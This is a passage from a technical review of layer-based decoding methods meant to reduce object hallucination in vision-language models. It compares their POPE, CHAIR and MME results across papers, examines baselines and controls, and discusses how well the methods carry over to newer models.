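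If the model hallucinates because visual evidence fails to reach the text tokens, changing the last layers should help little. Copying the text tokens' states from a run that gave the right answer should fix the error, but copying only the last position's late states should fix it only after the evidence has reached that position. Liu, Zhong and colleagues' sign reversal adds another possibility, that the components carrying the image information already favour the wrong object. In that case, neither moving their content nor protecting it from the prior would help.

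The explanations also make different predictions about longer captions. The prior account predicts that visual evidence weakens as a caption grows, because the language prior has more text to work with. The text-production account predicts no change, because the last layers do the same job at every step. VISTA's declining ranks seem to favour the prior account, but a correct word can also fall in rank because the caption has already used it, and models may leave small, unclear objects until last. A cleaner test would place the same unfinished sentence, such as "On the table there is a", after 20 words of accurate description and again after 200, with the same object still unmentioned. If the correct word's lead were smaller after 200 words, position in the text would itself be a cause of the fading.

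## Do the corrections reduce hallucination, and do they hold on newer models?

Every layer-based correction beat the uncorrected model in the paper that introduced it. Other groups have since tested three of them (DoLa, DeCo and DAMO) as baselines for their own methods and got much less consistent results. Part of the disagreement comes from the corrections, but much of it comes from the uncorrected model, whose score varies widely between papers.

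### Rerun and copied results

Researchers comparing their method with earlier ones can rerun those methods or copy the published figures. Copied figures come from another group's prompt, hardware and decoding strategy, so a small difference may not be due to the methods themselves.

Tang and colleagues, who developed DCLA, reran DoLa and DAMO at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable token, as in greedy search. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did the same for DoLa, DAMO and DeCo in *HalluRNN*. Both groups measured an average accuracy of 85.2% for uncorrected LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's COCO questions. Their figures for each kind of question differ by at most 0.1 points, so they probably ran the same set-up separately.

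Other papers seem to have copied at least some figures, as the EVA paper did with the POPE and CHAIR scores for DoLa and DeCo. The LISA paper's results for LLaVA-1.5 without correction also match the DeCo paper's. Back and colleagues probably copied all but one of the rival results in their AMBER table, since they mark only VCD on DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny as run with the official code.

*When Looking Is Not Enough*, which introduced LaSCD, mixes figures with different baselines in one table. For Qwen-VL, the table lists a method called AIR with a score of 185 on MME's existence subtask and a gain of 0.0, but it lists the uncorrected model at 180. The paper's POPE figures for DeCo on random questions, an accuracy of 86.66% and an F1 of 89.15%, can't both be right. Half the questions are about objects that are present, so a model with that accuracy can reach an F1 of at most 1/(1 + 0.1334), or 88.2%.

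### DeCo, DoLa and DAMO in other groups' tests

Yu and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, HalluRNN, to pass information from layer to layer while the rest of the model stayed fixed. Training used 17,000 examples and took about three hours on four graphics cards. They tested HalluRNN on LLaVA-1.5 alongside three decoding methods, DoLa, DAMO and DeCo. In the table, the POPE column averages nine sets of questions (three kinds for each of three image collections), and MMMU is a test of knowledge in many academic subjects.

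| Method | POPE accuracy | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per object | MM-Vet | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.3 | 50.8 | 14.2 | 31.1 | 34.2 |
| DoLa | 80.4 | 52.2 | 15.0 | 30.8 | 34.1 |
| DAMO | 81.2 | 53.6 | 14.9 | 32.2 | 34.4 |
| DeCo | 78.1 | 42.4 | 11.6 | 32.4 | 32.3 |
| HalluRNN | 81.9 | 33.4 | 11.2 | 33.0 | 34.6 |

DeCo's improvement in captions holds up well. It lowered the share of captions with an invented object by 8.4 points here, compared with 7.2 in its own paper. *When Looking Is Not Enough* also reports a drop of 7.2 points, from 50.0% to 42.8%. The captions there became slightly longer and still mentioned 76.7% of the objects, compared with 77.1% before, so the drop wasn't just a result of the captions saying less.

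On POPE, DeCo lowered accuracy on all nine sets, by between 0.8 and 3.5 points. The accuracy and F1 scores together show how it changed the answers. With $e$ for the share of wrong answers and $F$ for F1, the share of all questions to which the model correctly answers "yes" is

$$\text{correct "yes" share} = \frac{F\,e}{2(1-F)}.$$

On the adversarial COCO questions, the uncorrected model has $e = 0.203$ and $F = 0.817$, which means that correct "yes" answers made up 0.453 of all answers, out of a possible 0.5. The model therefore said yes to 90.6% of the objects that were present and 31.2% of those that were absent. With DeCo, these figures rose to 93.1% and 36.3%. Averaged over the three kinds of COCO question, DeCo raised the share of absent objects that the model said were present from about 20% to 25%, which is an increase in hallucination by POPE's own definition.

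It did so without making the model worse at telling present objects from absent ones. Signal detection theory has a measure for this, $d'$, which ignores how readily the model says "yes":

$$d' = z(\text{share of present objects affirmed}) - z(\text{share of absent objects affirmed}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. For the random, popular and adversarial COCO questions, $d'$ works out at 2.53, 2.22 and 1.81 without DeCo and 2.51, 2.20 and 1.83 with it. DeCo seems to have made LLaVA-1.5 more willing to say "yes" and changed little else. DAMO moved it slightly the other way, to affirming 90% of present objects and 18% of absent ones.

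Whether a push towards "yes" raises the score depends on how often the model already answers "yes". Uncorrected LLaVA-1.5 did so for about 55% of the COCO questions in Yu and colleagues' tests but only 41% in Bendre and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the prompts differed. Its accuracy was almost the same in both. DeCo's push would probably hurt in the first set-up and help in the second. This could explain why the DeCo paper found a gain of 4.5 points in F1 and Yu and colleagues found a loss in accuracy.

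The results on MME's four hallucination subtasks are similar. DeCo brought LLaVA-1.5 to 618.3 in the EVA paper and 608.3 in *When Looking Is Not Enough*. The uncorrected model scored 565.3 in the first, which used nucleus sampling, and 643.3 in the second. DeCo therefore raised the score by 53 points in the first paper and lowered it by 35 in the second, mostly because the baselines differed.

DeCo's results on other models are also uneven. *When Looking Is Not Enough* reports that DeCo lowered the MME hallucination score, where higher is better, from 703.3 to 610.5 for GLM-4V, a 9-billion-parameter model. Most of the loss was in position (156.7 to 105.5) and colour (178.3 to 145.0). For Qwen-VL, DeCo raised the total by 13 points, but the share of captions with an invented object rose from 6.8% to 12.2%, while the captions nearly doubled in length.

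EVA's rate for Qwen-VL was also 6.8%, which Zhou and colleagues suspected was due to very short sentences. The uncorrected captions in *When Looking Is Not Enough* were about a sixth as long as LLaVA-1.5's, which makes that explanation more likely.

### Baselines that sample at random

A model that samples its words will sometimes pick one to which it gave a low probability. Suppose that at every step the implausible words have a combined probability of 1%. In a caption of 100 words, the chance of picking at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Greedy search never picks them. On a yes/no question where the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, greedy search is always right and sampling is wrong 30% of the time.

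A correction that always takes the top token, or that excludes implausible words first, can therefore beat a sampled baseline without using any visual evidence. When Bendre and colleagues switched LLaVA-1.5 from sampling to greedy search, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 57.4% to 50.0%, which is about as large as DeCo's gain over greedy search.

Tri-layer decoding takes the top token at each step, so greedy search is the matching baseline. Its main result on POPE is a rise from 82.04% to 87.00% for LLaVA-1.5, but Back and colleagues don't state how they decoded the 82.04% baseline. The gain is 3.3 points over their own greedy baseline of 83.7%. It is only 1.5 to 1.8 points over the greedy baselines in other papers, which are 85.2% (Tang and colleagues, Yu and colleagues) and 85.5% (Bendre and colleagues).

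The comparison on MME is worse for the method. Tri-layer decoding raised LLaVA-1.5's score on the four hallucination subtasks from 509.3 to 653.3, but the uncorrected model with greedy search also scored 653.3 in Tang and colleagues' tests. EVA and DAID scored lower, at 651.7 and 633.7. Prompts may differ between these papers, but the reported gains of 74 to 144 points are hard to reconcile with an uncorrected model that scores as well as the corrected ones.

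The problem doesn't affect every result. The DeCo paper compares outputs produced with the same decoding method, either greedy search or nucleus sampling, and VISTA's main results also use greedy search on both sides.

### Controls that remove the visual evidence

Bendre and colleagues built controls to find out where the gains come from in another family of methods, which compare the model's normal scores with its scores for an altered input or a weakened run. The family includes VCD; instruction contrastive decoding (ICD), which puts a misleading instruction in the prompt; and self-introspective decoding (SID), which keeps only the least informative image tokens after the early layers. None of these methods takes its correction from an intermediate layer's scores, so the results don't directly apply to DeCo or DoLa, though the same controls could be applied to them.

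VCD and SID use the same plausibility constraint as DoLa. Bendre and colleagues sampled with this constraint alone, without any contrast. The table shows the percentage of captions with an invented object.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
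| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy search | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

On the two newer models, the constraint alone closed more than 90% of the gap between sampling and greedy search and did better than both contrastive methods. Plain greedy search did best on all three models.

If a layer-based method samples its tokens, this control would separate the effect of the constraint from that of the layers. If the method takes the top token, the control is plain greedy search, because the top token always passes the constraint. Tang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues have in effect run this control for DoLa, which changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on the COCO questions by −0.1 points in the first study and +0.1 in the second.

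**A constant shift.** On a yes/no question, any correction to the scores amounts to a number added to the lead of "yes" over "no". Bendre and colleagues replaced that number with a constant $b$, the same for all 9,000 questions, so the model answers "yes" whenever

$$\phi(h_N)_{\text{yes}} - \phi(h_N)_{\text{no}} + b > 0.$$

With the constant $b = 0.84$, LLaVA-1.5 reached 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for greedy search, 85.0% for VCD and ICD, and 85.9% for SID. The constant is the same for every image, and it helps because this model too often answers "no" about objects that are present. Bendre and colleagues chose it using the same 9,000 questions they scored, which slightly favours it, but a single number can't overfit that many questions by much.

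Applying the test to DeCo would mean replacing the anchor layer's contribution with its average over all questions. If accuracy stayed the same, the anchor layer would be adding a general preference for "yes" instead of evidence about the picture. The nearly unchanged $d'$ in Yu and colleagues' results suggests that accuracy would stay the same, at least on POPE. The constant's 86.9% is also very close to tri-layer decoding's 87.0% and LaSCD's 87.2%, though the set-ups differ.

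Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, and kept the constraint. Replacing VCD's contrast with this noise lowered LLaVA-1.5's per-caption hallucination rate from 57.2% to 51.4%. Replacing SID's made almost no difference (51.8% and 51.5%). So the content of the contrast did not help in captions, and VCD's contrast may have made them worse.

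Noise would be a weaker control for a layer-based method, because an intermediate layer's scores are much more like the last layer's than random numbers are. A stricter control would take the anchor layer's scores from a run with the same text but a different image. If captions improved just as much, the improvement couldn't come from visual evidence at that layer.

The layer papers' own ablations come closest to this test, but they vary the layer that supplies the scores and always use the correct image. When the DeCo paper randomly shifted the anchor layer by up to five layers, hallucination rates rose. In *When Looking Is Not Enough*, the full LaSCD method lowered LLaVA-1.5's per-caption hallucination rate from 50.0% to 40.6%. Using a fixed layer 20 lowered it to 45.4%, so about half of the reduction needed no rule for choosing a layer.

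Bendre and colleagues also tested whether the corrections respond to errors. For each question that LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes", they measured how far a method pushed the answer towards "no", and checked whether it pushed hallucinated answers further than correct ones. The AUC was 0.52 for VCD, which is close to chance, 0.64 for ICD and 0.69 for SID. VCD pushed 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". An artificial correction based on a presence probe scored 0.89, so the test can detect a selective correction. The same test would work for the term that DeCo adds or DoLa subtracts.

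### Results on newer models

Tang and colleagues first compared DCLA with DoLa and DAMO on four older models. The table shows how each method changed the total score on MME's ten perception subtasks (maximum 2,000).

| Model | Greedy search | DoLa | DAMO | DCLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1491.6 | +3.5 | +22.0 | +28.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1504.2 | −1.5 | −29.6 | +0.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 1519.3 | −3.9 | −47.4 | +6.4 |
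| mPLUG-Owl2 | 1459.5 | +2.8 | −56.6 | +3.9 |

DAMO helped LLaVA-1.5-7B and hurt the other three models. DoLa barely changed these totals, but it lowered LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on POPE's COCO questions by 2.1 to 3.4 points. DCLA never lowered a total, though its gains outside LLaVA-1.5-7B are tiny. Tang and colleagues chose separate settings for each model. For LLaVA-NeXT, each correction replaces only 4% of a drifting layer's state, compared with 18% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so it can't help or hurt LLaVA-NeXT much.

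The researchers then tested DCLA on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, again choosing settings for each model family. They compared it with DAMO and VCD but not with DoLa or DeCo. MME here covers all 14 subtasks, for a maximum score of 2,800.

| Model and test | Greedy search | DAMO | VCD | DCLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE accuracy | 87.70 | 87.43 | 88.62 | 88.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MME | 2301.8 | 2291.8 | 2330.1 | 2344.4 |
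| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE accuracy | 89.88 | 90.06 | 89.72 | 89.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MME | 2414.1 | 2398.8 | 2403.9 | 2429.1 |
| InternVL3-8B, POPE accuracy | 90.89 | 90.60 | 91.06 | 91.22 |
| InternVL3-8B, MME | 2359.8 | 2368.0 | 2337.8 | 2370.2 |

Tang and colleagues describe the dynamic version of DCLA as the only strategy that never lowers the score on any of four models. They were comparing it with versions of DCLA that correct a fixed range of layers, not with rival methods, and the claim doesn't hold for every test. Across eight measures on each of the three newer models, DCLA beat greedy search 20 times, tied once and lost three times. The losses, which include POPE accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B, were all under 0.3 points.

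DCLA carries over to newer models with small losses, but it changes POPE accuracy by less than 0.6 points. Bendre and colleagues got a larger gain for LLaVA-1.5 from a constant. On MME, DCLA raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 42.6 points, which is 1.5% of the maximum.

DAMO lowered all eight scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, including a 3.7-point drop on the Chinese version of MMBench, a general multiple-choice test. Its trigger relies on the logit lens, which Xiu and colleagues report gives no usable reading on that model. This could explain the losses, although the lens also failed on InternVL3-8B, where DAMO's results were mixed. DCLA compares hidden states directly, without the lens.

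These tests leave out long captions, where DeCo's improvement was most consistent. Tri-layer decoding was tested on captions from a somewhat newer model, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, but the improvement was much smaller than for LLaVA-1.5. Newer models also have fewer hallucinations to correct. In Bendre and colleagues' tests with greedy search, Qwen2.5-VL-7B invented an object in 22.8% of its captions, less than half the rate of LLaVA-1.5.

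### What the tests don't cover

Most of the methods depend on settings that their designers found on models with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters. DeCo's range of layers 20 to 28 has no obvious counterpart in a model of another depth. DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny has only 12 layers, so Back and colleagues ran a separate sweep to choose its visual layer, which was layer 4, a third of the way up. In LLaVA-1.5, their method mostly picks layers 29 and 31. Settings don't always transfer between tests of the same model either. When Yu and colleagues ran DAMO on MME with the settings meant for POPE, LLaVA-1.5's score fell by 128 points.

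The evidence also comes mainly from everyday photographs and the 80 COCO objects, and CHAIR doesn't count invented objects outside that list. In Yu and colleagues' POPE tests, DeCo lost an average of 1.2 points on COCO but 2.6 on each of the other two image collections. On VideoHallucer, a test of hallucination about videos, *When Looking Is Not Enough* lists identical scores for Video-LLaVA with and without DeCo in all six columns, so the correction probably changed almost no answers. The LaSCD researchers note that they haven't systematically tested demanding reasoning tasks or much larger models.

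All of these methods need the hidden states or scores of intermediate layers. Users of a commercial model's API get only text and sometimes a few probabilities, so only the company that runs the model could apply the corrections. In Tang and colleagues' timing tests, DCLA increased the time per question by 14% for Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B and by 135% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while DAMO increased it by 84% to 267% on the same models.
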